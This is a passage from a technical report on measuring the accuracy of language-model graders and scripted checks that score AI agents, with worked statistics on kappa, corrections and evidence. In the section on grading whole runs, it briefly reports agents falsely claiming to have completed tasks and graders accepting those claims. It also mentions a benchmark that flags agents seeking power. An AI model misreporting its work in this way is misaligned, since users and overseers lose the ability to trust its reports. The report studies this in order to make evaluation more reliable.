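The annotator passed 90 of the 100 runs, so a program that passed every run would have agreed with the annotator more often than the grader did. The grader flagged 21 runs, including only four of the ten with implausible users. The annotator had passed the other 17.

The benchmark's makers used this grader to check their main results. They removed every run in which it had flagged the simulated user, found the ranking of the agents almost unchanged, and took this as evidence that bad simulated users had not distorted the ranking. But if the grader made errors at the same rates across all the runs, this step removed about a fifth of them and lowered the share with an implausible user only from 10% to about 8%. The ranking would therefore probably have changed little even if those users had distorted it.

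Kappa reveals the problem here, but it also depends on the mix of labels. If the grader kept the same error rates but half of the simulated users were implausible, agreement would fall from 77% to 61%, while kappa would rise from 0.14 to 0.21. A difference in kappa between two benchmarks can therefore come partly from their label mixes rather than from the graders. Error rates are better for comparing graders, but they are hard to measure when a label is rare. The grader spotted 40% of the implausible users, but there were only ten such runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%.

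### Errors in opposite directions

*MM-ToolSandBox* also compares four models as the first grader, which judges the agent. By majority vote, three annotators passed 44 of the same 100 runs. The error counts below are calculated from the published error rates.

| Grader | Agreement | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Success rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 10 | 3 | 51% |
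| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86% | 2 | 12 | 34% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 9 | 7 | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 2 | 18 | 28% |

Qwen and Sonnet have almost the same agreement, but their success rates are 17 points apart. Disagreement is the share of runs wrongly passed plus the share wrongly failed, whereas the error in the reported success rate is the first share minus the second. A grader that agrees with people on 86% of a sample can therefore misstate the success rate in that sample by anything up to 14 points.

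Gemini comes closest to the human figure because the successes it wrongly rejects nearly offset the failures it wrongly passes. These errors would not cancel for a much weaker agent, which would have few successes to reject and many failures to pass. If the error rates stayed the same, an agent with a true success rate of 10% would score 23% under Gemini and 10.5% under Sonnet.

The benchmark uses Sonnet as its grader because Sonnet seldom passes a failed run. On the full benchmark, the smallest agent, Qwen 3.5-4B, scored 11.6% with Sonnet as the grader and 21.3% with Qwen 3.5-397B. The agents ranked in nearly the same order under each grader, so the choice of grader affected the scores much more than the ranking.

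A grader can also be fair on one type of task and lenient on another. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents that extend a web application through ten successive requests. A browser agent tries out the result and scores each test 0, 0.5 or 1. Functional tests check a new feature, integration tests check that it works with earlier ones, and backward tests repeat an earlier test. Annotators scored 100 tests of each type without seeing the browser agent's scores.

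Exact agreement was 87% or 88% for all three types, but the average scores differed. People gave the functional tests an average of 0.775 and the integration tests 0.720, while the grader gave both 0.770. Nukrai and colleagues report that integration is the hardest part of the benchmark, so lenient grading there would make the published gap smaller than the real one.

The evidence for this unevenness is suggestive rather than firm. The grader overstated integration scores by 0.050 (95% interval 0.009 to 0.091) and understated functional scores by 0.005. These errors differ by 0.055, but the published intervals imply a margin of error of about 0.064, which is larger than the difference itself.

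In the same check, the grader matched 96% of the full scores people gave but only 11 of their 26 half scores. *STALE*'s grader also did worse on open requests than on direct questions. Both graders' overall agreement rates therefore depend on how many hard cases the sample contains.

### Correcting the reported rate

An evaluator who knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity can work back from the reported success rate to the true one. The grader's passes consist of the right answers that it recognises and the not-correct ones that it lets through:

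observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language model graders. The correction requires the denominator to be above zero, which means the grader must do better than chance.

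The grader in the earlier made-up 200-run table has a sensitivity of 95% (76 of 80) and a specificity of 96.7% (116 of 120). The next table applies those rates to three agents.

| True success rate | Reported rate | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% | 96.5% | 0.825 |
| 40% | 40.0% | 96.0% | 0.917 |
| 90% | 85.8% | 95.2% | 0.773 |

Agreement hardly changes, but the grader overestimates the weak agent's success rate and underestimates the strong agent's. The bias is zero when the true success rate is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 40% here. The success rate in the 200-run sample was also 40%, with the grader and the person each passing 80 runs. An evaluator who compared only those totals would have concluded that the grader was unbiased.

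The same errors also shrink the measured gap between agents. The strongest and weakest agents in the table are 80 points apart, but their graded scores are 73.3 points apart. The measured gap equals the actual gap times sensitivity + specificity − 1 (the Youden index), which is 0.917 here. Less accurate graders distort scores far more. A grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, an example from Lee and colleagues, overstates every success rate below 75%.

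### Wrong answers and missing answers

The correction treats all runs that are not correct as one group, which can mislead even an evaluator who wants only a pass-or-fail score. In the 200-run sample, the grader passed four of the 60 wrong answers and none of the 60 runs that stalled or abstained. Its specificity was therefore 93.3% for wrong answers and 100% for the other failures. The combined figure of 96.7% applies only to agents whose failures are split evenly between the two groups.

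Two agents can each be right in 10% of their runs, even if one gives a wrong answer in the remaining 90% and the other stalls or abstains.

| | Always answers | Never gives a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 10% | 10% |
| Reported rate | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| After the pooled correction | 13.3% | 6.7% |

The grader scores two equally successful agents 6 points apart, and the correction widens the gap to 6.5 points because it divides every difference by 0.917. After correction, the agent that guesses appears to succeed twice as often as the one that doesn't guess.

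The evaluator can avoid this by keeping the labels separate. If the person and the grader both use all four labels, the hand-labelled sample shows how often the grader gives each label to each kind of run. The observed share of "correct" verdicts is then 0.95 × the true share of correct runs + 0.067 × the true share of wrong ones, with nothing added for stalls or abstentions. The other three labels give similar equations, and solving all four together recovers the true shares. Lee and colleagues describe an extension of their method to more than two categories. But the labelled sample has to cover each kind of run, and 30 stalled runs show only roughly how the grader treats stalls.

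### Samples chosen by the grader's verdict

Evaluators often label equal numbers of passes and failures so that neither group is too small. *TeleGen* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for a system that repairs AI-written web applications using records of what happened when a browser agent tried them out. The browser agent was also the grader, and it passed 493 of 647 tasks (76.2%). An annotator who couldn't see its verdicts reviewed 30 tasks it had passed and 30 it had failed, and confirmed 28 of the passes and 26 of the failures.

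Agreement in the sample was 54 out of 60, or 90.0%. But passes make up about three quarters of the full run and only half of the sample, so Luo and colleagues reweighted the two halves:

0.762 × 28/30 + 0.238 × 26/30 = 91.7%

This changes the agreement rate only slightly. It has a much larger effect on the correction, as calculations from the same counts show.

| | 60 tasks without reweighting | Reweighted to 647 tasks |
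|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| Sensitivity | 87.5% | 95.7% |
| Specificity | 92.9% | 80.2% |
| Corrected success rate | 85.9% | 74.3% |

Without reweighting, the sample contains too many answers that the grader failed, so the grader seems to reject right answers more often than it does. The correction then adds almost 10 points to a score that was probably about 2 points too high. The simplest way to avoid this mistake is to estimate the true rate directly, without using sensitivity and specificity. People confirmed 28 of the 30 passes and overturned 4 of the 30 failures, so the estimate is 0.762 × 28/30 + 0.238 × 4/30 = 74.3%. With only 60 labels, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the reported 76.2% could well be right.

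### Uncertainty in the corrected rate

A corrected rate is uncertain for two reasons. The agent attempted a limited number of tasks, and the evaluator estimated the grader's error rates from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues combine both in an approximate variance:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + t² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate over n graded runs and t is the corrected rate. The grader's specificity s₀ is estimated from m₀ runs that people labelled not correct, and its sensitivity s₁ from m₁ runs labelled correct. Lee and colleagues then slightly adjust the confidence interval so that it also works with few labels.

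Suppose the grader from the 200-run sample reports 12.5% for a new agent over 1,000 runs. The corrected rate is 10%, and the basic formula gives a margin of about 3.9 points, more than the 2.5-point bias that the correction removed. Grading more runs, however many, could not reduce the margin below 3.2 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

An evaluator who can collect 200 human labels could also skip the grader and have people label 200 of the new agent's runs. At a success rate of 10%, the margin of error would be 4.2 points, only slightly wider than with the grader. At 50%, it would be 6.9 points, compared with 4.6 for the corrected rate, so the grader is more useful at that success rate.

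Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats human labels alone, assuming the evaluator can grade as many runs as needed. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. At 90%, the correction is better when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, and none was accurate enough. One was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. A grader with a reference answer will often be well above 85%.

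The main source of uncertainty depends on the agent's score. For a weak agent, most of the uncertainty comes from specificity, so Lee and colleagues advise labelling more answers that are not correct. In the 10% example, about 85% of the labels should go to such answers. But nobody knows which answers those are before labelling them, and choosing them by the grader's verdict requires the reweighting described above.

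The correction is least reliable when the label is very rare. *SysAdmin* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents seek power while doing a task, used Lee and colleagues' correction after its grader had flagged 51 of 2,800 runs. A grader that wrongly flagged 2% of innocent runs would produce about 56 flags even if no agent had sought power. For illustration, with an assumed sensitivity of 90%, the correction turns the 51 flags into an estimate of 26 real cases if specificity is 99%, and 41 if it is 99.5%. To measure specificity to within half a percentage point, people would have to label about 1,500 innocent runs. Reading all 51 flagged runs takes far less work and shows which flags are right, but it cannot reveal cases that the grader missed.

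### Prediction-powered inference

A newer approach, prediction-powered inference, corrects the score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. In its original form, the evaluator takes the grader's pass rate over all the runs and subtracts the average amount by which it overstated success in a hand-labelled sample. A later version, PPI++, adds a weight w that controls how much the grader counts:

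estimate = human pass rate in the labelled sample + w × (grader's pass rate on the unlabelled runs − grader's pass rate in the labelled sample)

The evaluator ignores the grader when w = 0 and uses the original method when w = 1. The best weight depends on how closely the grader's verdicts match the human labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare this approach with Rogan and Gladen's correction in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They prove that, for large samples and an imperfect grader, even the original form has lower variance than the older correction. With the best weight, PPI++ has the lowest variance that any well-behaved method can achieve for pass-or-fail labels.

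Another test of the methods used human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with each of three other models. It kept 10% of the votes as labels, 41 to 49 per pair, and used two language models as graders. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide, while those from the older correction were 76 to 96 points, too wide to be useful. Intervals from the uncorrected grader were narrow but in several cases never contained the true rate.

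However, a standard calculation suggests that the human labels alone would have given intervals of about 23 to 26 points. The graders were so inaccurate, with Youden indices between 0.14 and 0.46, that even the best method could gain almost nothing from them. Prediction-powered inference protects an evaluator from a poor grader but can't make that grader's labels more informative.

It also needs the labelled runs to be a random sample of the runs being scored. The 100 labelled runs in *MM-ToolSandBox* can show what happens when they aren't. Sonnet passed 34 of them and people passed 44, so the original method would add 10 points to a score. Rogan and Gladen's correction instead uses Sonnet's error rates from the same runs.

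| Agent | Sonnet's score | Adding 10 points | Rogan and Gladen's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 48.8% | 58.8% | 65.4% |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 11.6% | 21.6% | 11.6% |

Most of Sonnet's errors were rejections of successful runs, and a weak agent has few successful runs to reject, so adding the same 10 points to every agent's success rate makes little sense. The labelled sample contained no runs by Qwen 3.5-4B, only runs by much stronger agents. Rogan and Gladen's correction accounts for differences in success rate, but with so few labels, its estimate for Opus has a margin of error of about 15 points.

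In Lee and colleagues' simulations too, prediction-powered inference was biased when the success rate in the labelled sample differed from the rate being estimated, but the older correction was not. Chen and colleagues leave this situation to future work, so their advice suits an evaluator who can label a random sample of each agent's runs. An evaluator who has to reuse old labels can follow Lee and colleagues' advice instead, provided that the grader's error rates are the same for the new agent.

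### When error rates change with the agent

That condition often fails. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested it on 35 versions of a coding agent, which ran the same simple program with different models and settings. Each version tried to fix 250 real software bugs, and the software's own tests determined whether a fix worked. Three language models judged the fixes from the bug report and the changed code, without seeing the test results.

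How often a grader passed a failed fix depended heavily on which agent wrote it. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader, this false-pass rate ranged from 7.5% to 95.0% across agents. With GPT-6 Sol, the strictest of the three graders, it ranged from 2.0% to 69.0%. The rate tended to be higher for more capable agents, even when Li compared failed fixes for the same bug. Eight versions of a different coding agent showed the same pattern. Stronger agents may write failed fixes that look more convincing, but Li's data are not enough to establish the cause.

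This makes it risky to calibrate a grader on an old version of an agent and use the result for the new one. Suppose both versions succeed half the time and the grader's sensitivity is 90% for each, but it passes 40% of the old version's failures and 50% of the new version's. The reported success rates are 65% and 70%, so the new version seems 5 points better. Correcting both with the old error rates gives 50% and (0.70 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 60%. The false improvement doubles because the correction divides it by the Youden index for the old version, 0.50. The same division widened the gap between the agent that guesses and the one that doesn't.

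Li compared 20 pairs of older and newer versions. Without correction, the graders misjudged the difference between two versions by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the grades based on the older version's labels raised the average error to 19.5 points. On web-browsing runs with expert labels, the same procedure raised the error from 4.3 to 6.7 points. The coding graders had an unusually hard job because they had neither a reference solution nor test results, so the damage should be smaller for graders that compare short answers with a reference. The tests are also imperfect, and people have not yet checked the disputed fixes.

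Uncorrected scores were still good enough to roughly rank the 35 versions, but they were less reliable for small upgrades. In one case, the tests showed a change of −0.4 points, while scores from two of the graders showed statistically significant gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points. Across the 60 combinations of grader and version pair, the graders' scores showed eight improvements that the tests could not confirm.

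An update can also make an agent's work easier to grade. *TeleGen* solved 106 tasks that a simpler repair method had failed, and Luo and colleagues inspected 30 of them. In four, the application had already worked, and the repair had only made the result easier for the browser agent to use or see. If the same share applies to all 106, easier grading accounts for about 14 of these successes, or 2 points of *TeleGen*'s 8.5-point advantage. Nobody checked the 51 tasks on which the simpler method did better.

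Li recommends labelling the current outputs of both versions on the same tasks and combining those labels with the grader's verdicts through prediction-powered inference. This removes the bias but saves little human work. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the grader's verdicts made the interval for the difference only 5% narrower than using the human labels alone. Two versions of an agent tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so few tasks provide information about the difference. A grader that estimates one agent's success rate well may be much less useful for comparing two.

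### A regression model of the grader

With several graders and agents, an evaluator can estimate all these effects together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out the UK AI Security Institute's framework for doing so, which treats each score as the result of several influences. For pass-or-fail labels, a simple version is

log-odds of a pass = average + grader effect + agent effect + effect of this grader on this agent

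The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of a pass and the chance of a fail. The grader effect shows whether the language model is stricter or more lenient than people overall. The last term shows whether the language model treats one agent differently from the rest, for example by favouring an agent built on the same model. Researchers can add terms for the length of an answer or for individual questions. UK AISI notes that the same approach works for ratings and counts of errors.

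The model is Bayesian, so each effect comes with a range of plausible values. Researchers can decide in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible and check whether the whole range falls within that limit. They can also simulate new scores from the fitted model to put a margin of error on the agreement rate, and separate random disagreement from consistent bias.

Gemini passed 46 of the *MM-ToolSandBox* runs and people passed 44, so a statistical model with only a grader effect would find almost no difference between them, despite 16 disagreements. Detecting those disagreements requires terms for how each grader treats each run. The model also needs human labels for every agent being compared, because otherwise a grader's bias towards an agent would look the same as better performance by that agent. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the framework on simulated data, where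 they know the right answer, so their examples show that it can recover such biases but not how large the biases are in real evaluations.

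## Whether a grader must see more than the final answer

Some grading errors happen because the grader lacks the evidence it needs. The graders described at the start of this report read only the agent's final response and a reference answer. That may be enough for a short factual question, because the answer is right or wrong however the agent found it. But when a task changes something, such as placing an order or editing a file, the response contains only the agent's claim to have done it, so the grader arguably needs the record of the agent's actions or the final state of the website or computer. Each kind of evidence brings its own errors.

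### Grading text against a reference

A grader that sees only text relies heavily on the reference answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how well graders perform without a correct reference. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. Six models answered the questions, and people labelled each of the 1,200 responses three times. Five of the models then graded the responses with a reference written by people, a reference they had written themselves, or no reference.

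Every grader agreed with the experts most when it had the human reference. The benefit was largest on questions the grader couldn't answer itself. In one test, GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference to pick the correct one of two responses. Its kappa was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others. A much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, could grade better with human references than GPT-4o could without them.

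A grader does worse with a wrong reference than with none. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong. Krumdick and colleagues also found unintended errors in MT-Bench's own references, which GPT-4 had written. Of the references for the 40 questions, 15 contained a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

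A grader with a correct reference still has to find the agent's answer in its response. In Zheng and Hsu's test on data-analysis tasks, the careful script and the language model recognised most of the correct answers, but this depended on a follow-up message. The agent was designed for conversation and tended to end its turn with suggestions for next steps. If the software found no number in the response, or more than three candidates, it asked the agent to reply with only a single number. It did this on 98 of the 153 tasks, and in 94 of those 98 the agent then gave an answer that the software could grade.

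| | Without the follow-up | With the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a gradable answer | 36% | 97% |
| Recall of the careful script | 24% | 86% |
| Recall of the language model | 35% | 97% |

In one case, the agent correctly calculated 4.4 but then added a numbered list of suggestions, and the script couldn't separate the answer from the other numbers.

Poor extraction doesn't explain all the low figures in the left column. When the language model reread the 94 original responses, it found an answer in only 16, and eight of those were correct. In many of the other 78, the agent may not have stated an answer until the software asked, so a grader with four labels might have labelled those runs stalled. Repeating the original question in the follow-up made no difference, which suggests that the agent needed the format rather than a reminder of the task. But a follow-up can lead an agent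 to recalculate, so evaluators should send every agent the same message and keep both responses.

### Grading the whole run

Xue and colleagues tested WebJudge on a collection of agent runs from *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025). Six experts reviewed the screenshots, the actions and the agent's stated reasoning from the runs. They recorded whether the agent had achieved its goal, whether it had taken unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it had got stuck repeating itself. A second expert relabelled some of the runs and agreed with the first on success 89.3% of the time.

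Lù and colleagues compared these labels with 12 language model graders and with the scripted rules that the original benchmarks use. Most of the graders received the agent's actions and reasoning, plus the final page as a screenshot or as text. None reached 70% precision, so more than three in ten of the runs each grader passed had failed. The most precise grader, based on GPT-4o, passed 83.1% of the successful runs. The rules had a higher precision, 83.8%, but passed only 55.9% of the successful runs. One rule accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and so failed an agent that had named the park in a full sentence.

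| Agent | Success rate: experts | Success rate: GPT-4o grader | Success rate: scripted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 38.0% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 35.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 31.7% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (no image tasks) | 17.0% | 17.5% | 13.3% |

The rules ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead. The language model grader got the order right but overstated Qwen2.5-VL's success rate by more than nine points. The rules would be better for a developer who needs reliable examples of success to train on, but the language model ranked these four agents more accurately.

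Like WebVoyager's grader, the GPT-4o grader sometimes accepted an agent's false claims. When a user asked for the item in the second row and second column, one agent opened an item in the first row and wrote that it was the right one. The grader, which had no screenshot, accepted this. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed success, and the grader repeated the claim. Showing a grader the record of a run therefore does little to prevent such errors if most of that record is the agent's own commentary.

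The graders' results on the other two questions were very different. GPT-4o detected repetition with 80.4% precision and 96.9% recall, probably because repeated actions are easy to see in a list. For side effects, its precision was 7.7%, only slightly above the 6.5% that flagging every run would have given. The published figures imply that the experts found side effects in 72 of the 1,106 test runs, while GPT-4o flagged about 860. Checking a grader only on success therefore doesn't show that it will recognise harmful actions.

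Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, measured how much it helps a grader to see the rest of the run as well as the final answer. They had people label 931 runs by phone agents, then tested several grading methods, each with five language models.

| What the grader sees | Accuracy across the five models |
|---|---|
| Final screen only | 76.4–83.8% |
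| Final screen and a text summary of every step | 82.8–89.3% |
| Actions and up to 48 screenshots from the whole run | 84.9–90.9% |

The prompts differed too, so the extra evidence may not explain the whole improvement. But a final screen often can't show whether the agent did everything. If a user asks for an alarm and then a message to a friend, the last screen may show only the message. More images don't always improve accuracy. At about the same cost, GPT-5-mini was 91.2% accurate with 16 fairly sharp screenshots and 86.6% accurate with 192 blurry ones.

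The way a grader reads the run also matters. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 26 simulated iPhone apps, with a checklist for each task. One grader looked at all the screenshots and actions together. Another judged each step separately and counted a criterion as met if any step seemed to meet it. On 128 runs that people had labelled, the whole-run grader agreed with them about success 89% of the time (kappa 0.77), compared with 80% for the step-by-step grader (kappa 0.61). Of 1,094 checklist criteria, the step-by-step grader passed 188 that people had failed, while the whole-run grader passed 79.

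The counting rule makes the step-by-step grader lenient. If the grader wrongly marks an unmet criterion as met on 1% of steps, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error in a 40-step run is 1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup> = 33%. The rule also gives credit for work that the agent later undoes. Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in a method that divides the task into sub-goals and looks for each one in a few screenshots at a time. The method was 78.1% to 83.7% accurate, hardly better than looking at the final screen alone.

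Claude Opus 4.6 produced all 128 runs. The whole-run grader's kappa was only 0.49 on 32 runs by Gemini 3 Flash and 0.60 on 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini. The choice of the grader's model mattered as much as the method. When Jang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 Mini with the larger GPT-5.4 as the grader, kappa on the original runs fell to 0.51 because the new grader failed 27 runs that people had passed.

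Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) found in *BROWSERARENA* that screen recordings could make a grader agree less often with users. Users watched two agents attempt the same task, then picked the better one or called a tie. On 25 of these tasks, GPT-4o matched the user's choice 79% of the time when given a text record of the runs, 68% with both the text and the recordings, and 48% with the recordings alone.

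The drop from 79% to 68% amounts to about three tasks, and the users' choices were an uncertain standard. The majority vote of a new group of people matched those choices on only 63.2% of the tasks, although the match was perfect once ties were left out. The result is weak evidence against showing graders the screen, especially compared with Wang and colleagues' 931 runs. Lù and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o mini suggest that showing the grader the final page helps, but that showing it in two forms helps no more than either form alone. F1 was 66.7% without the page, 70.8% with a screenshot of it, 71.7% with its text and 70.6% with both.

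### Scripted checks

A script can inspect the result of a task directly, for example by looking up an order in a shop's database. An agent's false claims don't affect the verdict, and the script returns the same verdict each time it checks the same result. But the script's author has to anticipate every acceptable result.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that such scripts had marked as failures. Two language models labelled every run. Two groups of people labelled 104 of the runs blind, including every run on which the models disagreed. Of the 150 failure verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of these, the script had rejected a valid solution, and in the other seven the task was impossible as set.

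| Benchmark | What the script checks | Failures audited | Valid solutions rejected | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of a virtual computer | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answer text, web address and page content | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, for tasks that involve images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answer from the open web against a reference | 23 | 0 | 5 |

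One OSWorld task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, some agents encountered a broken search engine or a CAPTCHA.

The web runs came from Lù and colleagues' collection, so the new audit can be compared with their experts' labels. Judged by those labels, 24% of WebArena's failure verdicts and 15% of VisualWebArena's were wrong, close to the audit's 22% and 13%.

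The 15.3% applies only to failures. If a script passes an agent in 20% of its runs and wrongly rejects valid solutions in 10.7% of the rest, the share Dong and colleagues found, the true success rate is 20% + 0.107 × 80% = 28.6%, assuming all the passes are right. But some passes are wrong too. Dong and colleagues didn't check any, but the experts in Lù and colleagues' study rejected 16% of the runs the rules had passed.

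Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, checked both passes and failures on four benchmarks for agents that use software tools. Three experts reviewed 496 runs and disagreed with 92 of the official labels, or 18.5%. Only two of the four benchmarks rely mainly on scripts.

| Benchmark | Main grading method | Labels checked | Labels the experts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
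| τ²-Bench | Scripts | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| BFCL | Scripts | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Language model | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Language model | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

The experts rejected 16% of the labels on the two scripted benchmarks and 22% on the other two. The benchmarks have different tasks, and the error rate varies widely within each method, so we can't tell from the audit which method is better.

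Scripts can fail a correct answer or pass an agent that didn't do the task. In one τ²-Bench task, a user cancelled some flights and asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the script failed it because the response didn't contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another task, a user wanted to return two orders, and the agent only transferred the conversation to a human. The script compared the database with the expected final state, which was the same as the initial state, so the agent passed without doing what the user had asked.

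LiveMCPBench's grader is a language model that writes new criteria for each task every time it runs. Over 23 complete repetitions with the same agent, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The agent's behaviour also varied between repetitions, so the grader doesn't account for the whole range.

*Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) compares scripts and language models more fairly, by using both to grade each run on 65 mock websites built for the study. The scripts examined the log of requests that the agent's browser sent to the server. The language model received the same log, plus screenshots and written criteria. A person then labelled 120 runs without seeing either verdict. The sample overrepresented runs on which the two graders disagreed, so the researchers reweighted it to represent all the runs.

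The language model was right on 92.2% of runs (95% interval 84.5% to 98.1%) and the scripts on 88.9% (81.0% to 94.8%). Two people agreed with each other on 93.2% of the runs that neither found unclear. The intervals overlap too much to say that the language model was better, but it was at least comparable to the scripts when given the server log.

The audit also found errors that comparing the two graders would have missed. Both graders failed the same 60% of runs, but when the person checked a sample of 30 of these, they judged that three had succeeded. After reweighting, those three runs account for about three quarters of the language model's estimated errors, although an estimate based on three runs is very rough.

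An evaluator can also combine the methods. In their own benchmark, Vaghasiya and colleagues first use scripts to check facts, such as whether the agent created a file. A language model then judges qualities such as how clearly the agent reported its work, but it can't overturn a failed check. The benchmark's grades agreed with those of experts on 401 of 420 runs (95.5%) and were too strict in all 19 disagreements. This design is likely to be strict because each additional check can only turn a pass into a failure. The tasks were new, so the result isn't directly comparable with the error rates in the audit.

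The opposite arrangement, in which a language model reviews only the answers a script has rejected, suits short answers. But when an agent can falsely claim to have done something, the language model may pass false claims that the script rejected.

### Matching the evidence to the task

For a short factual answer, the grader needs the question, the agent's response and a verified reference answer. The rest of the run adds little, unless the evaluator also wants to know whether the agent found the answer or guessed it.

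For tasks that change something, a script works best when the result is a record with few acceptable forms, as in WorkArena. The script should check that the requested change happened, since an unchanged database can otherwise count as success. Checking for unwanted changes is harder. BFCL's scripts sometimes compare whole records when only a few fields matter, and fail runs over differences as small as punctuation. If many results are acceptable, or the user has restricted how the agent may work, a language model should grade the whole run. It should be given the agent's reasoning, along with screenshots or server logs to check the agent's claims against.

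People who label runs to test a grader should have at least the evidence the grader has. If the grader has a server log and the people have only screenshots, they may mark a correct verdict as wrong because the screenshots don't show the evidence for it. Labels can change with the evidence. When Zheng and Hsu's annotator judged answers from excerpts of up to 100 characters, 17 of the 153 labels differed from those based on the full record.

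When people have more evidence than the grader, it may disagree with them because it lacks that evidence, not because it judges poorly. Lù and colleagues' experts saw the screenshots from each step and could open the website, while most of the graders were given only the final page. People who see only the agent's response, however, may accept the same false claims as the grader and agree with it when both are wrong.

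One solution is to have people label each run twice, first from the grader's evidence and then from everything available. Comparing the grader with the first set of labels tests its judgement, and comparing the two sets shows how much the missing evidence matters. Dong and colleagues made a similar comparison by having their two language models judge with and without screenshots. Without them, the models changed 12 and 13 of their 150 verdicts. The number of wrongly rejected solutions they found fell from 14 to eight for one model and from ten to six for the other.

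## How far human labels can serve as the standard

An agreement rate is only as reliable as the human labels behind it. Even with all the evidence, people disagree about what counts as correct, and they miss things in long runs. A team can also raise its agreement rate without improving the grader by changing how it settles disputes or which runs it picks to label.

### Disagreement between people

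Two people who read the same run and the same rules often disagree on some questions. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, examined 120 runs from τ²-Bench, in which customer-service agents read and change airline and retail records under a written policy. Im and a colleague labelled every run separately, without seeing any automatic verdict. They agreed in 84.2% of runs on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, in 75.0% on whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone, and in only 65.0% on whether it had followed the policy.

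The two annotators then held one planned meeting and adopted a narrower rule. A run now complied with the policy if its final state did, even if the agent had made a mistake and corrected it. Working separately, they relabelled all 120 runs. Agreement on policy rose to 74.2%, but kappa fell from 0.317 to 0.306.

Kappa fell because both annotators now chose "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to 63%. Im had also planned to report Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "compliant" labels. Chance agreement calculated this way shrinks as the labels become more lopsided, and AC1 rose from 0.315 to 0.595.

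The two statistics moved in opposite directions, so the underlying counts are more informative. The published figures imply that in the second round both annotators found a violation in 13 runs and only one did in another 31. They therefore agreed on 30% of the 44 runs in which either saw a violation. Most of their agreement was on compliant runs, so AC1 is too favourable a measure for anyone who wants a grader to catch violations.

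The annotators settled the remaining disagreements by discussion. The final labels contain 37 policy violations, and by the same arithmetic 24 of them came out of that discussion, so a grader tested on these labels is largely being compared with its outcome. A rule that calls every run compliant matched the final policy labels more often than any of the four main automatic evaluators did, but the uncertainty in the labels may explain part of that gap.

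Agreement also rose partly because the question changed. A violation that the agent later corrected could count against it in the first round but not in the second. An evaluator who cares about violations that are later corrected would need labels made under a different rule, however well people agree under the second round's rule.

Disagreement between annotators limits how closely any grader can match their labels. In a simple model where two annotators are equally accurate and err independently, if they agree on 74.2% of runs, each is right on about 85%. Even a perfect grader would therefore match either annotator on only about 85% of runs.

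Im kept the original labels and tested the conclusions by repeating the comparison of evaluators with only the labels on which the annotators had agreed independently. This left between 89 and 101 runs per question. The main results held for handling the request and for changing the database. On policy, the ranking of the evaluators changed, so Im makes no claim about which evaluator judges policy best. Any team with two independent sets of labels can run the same test to see which of its conclusions the labels support.

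### Human mistakes

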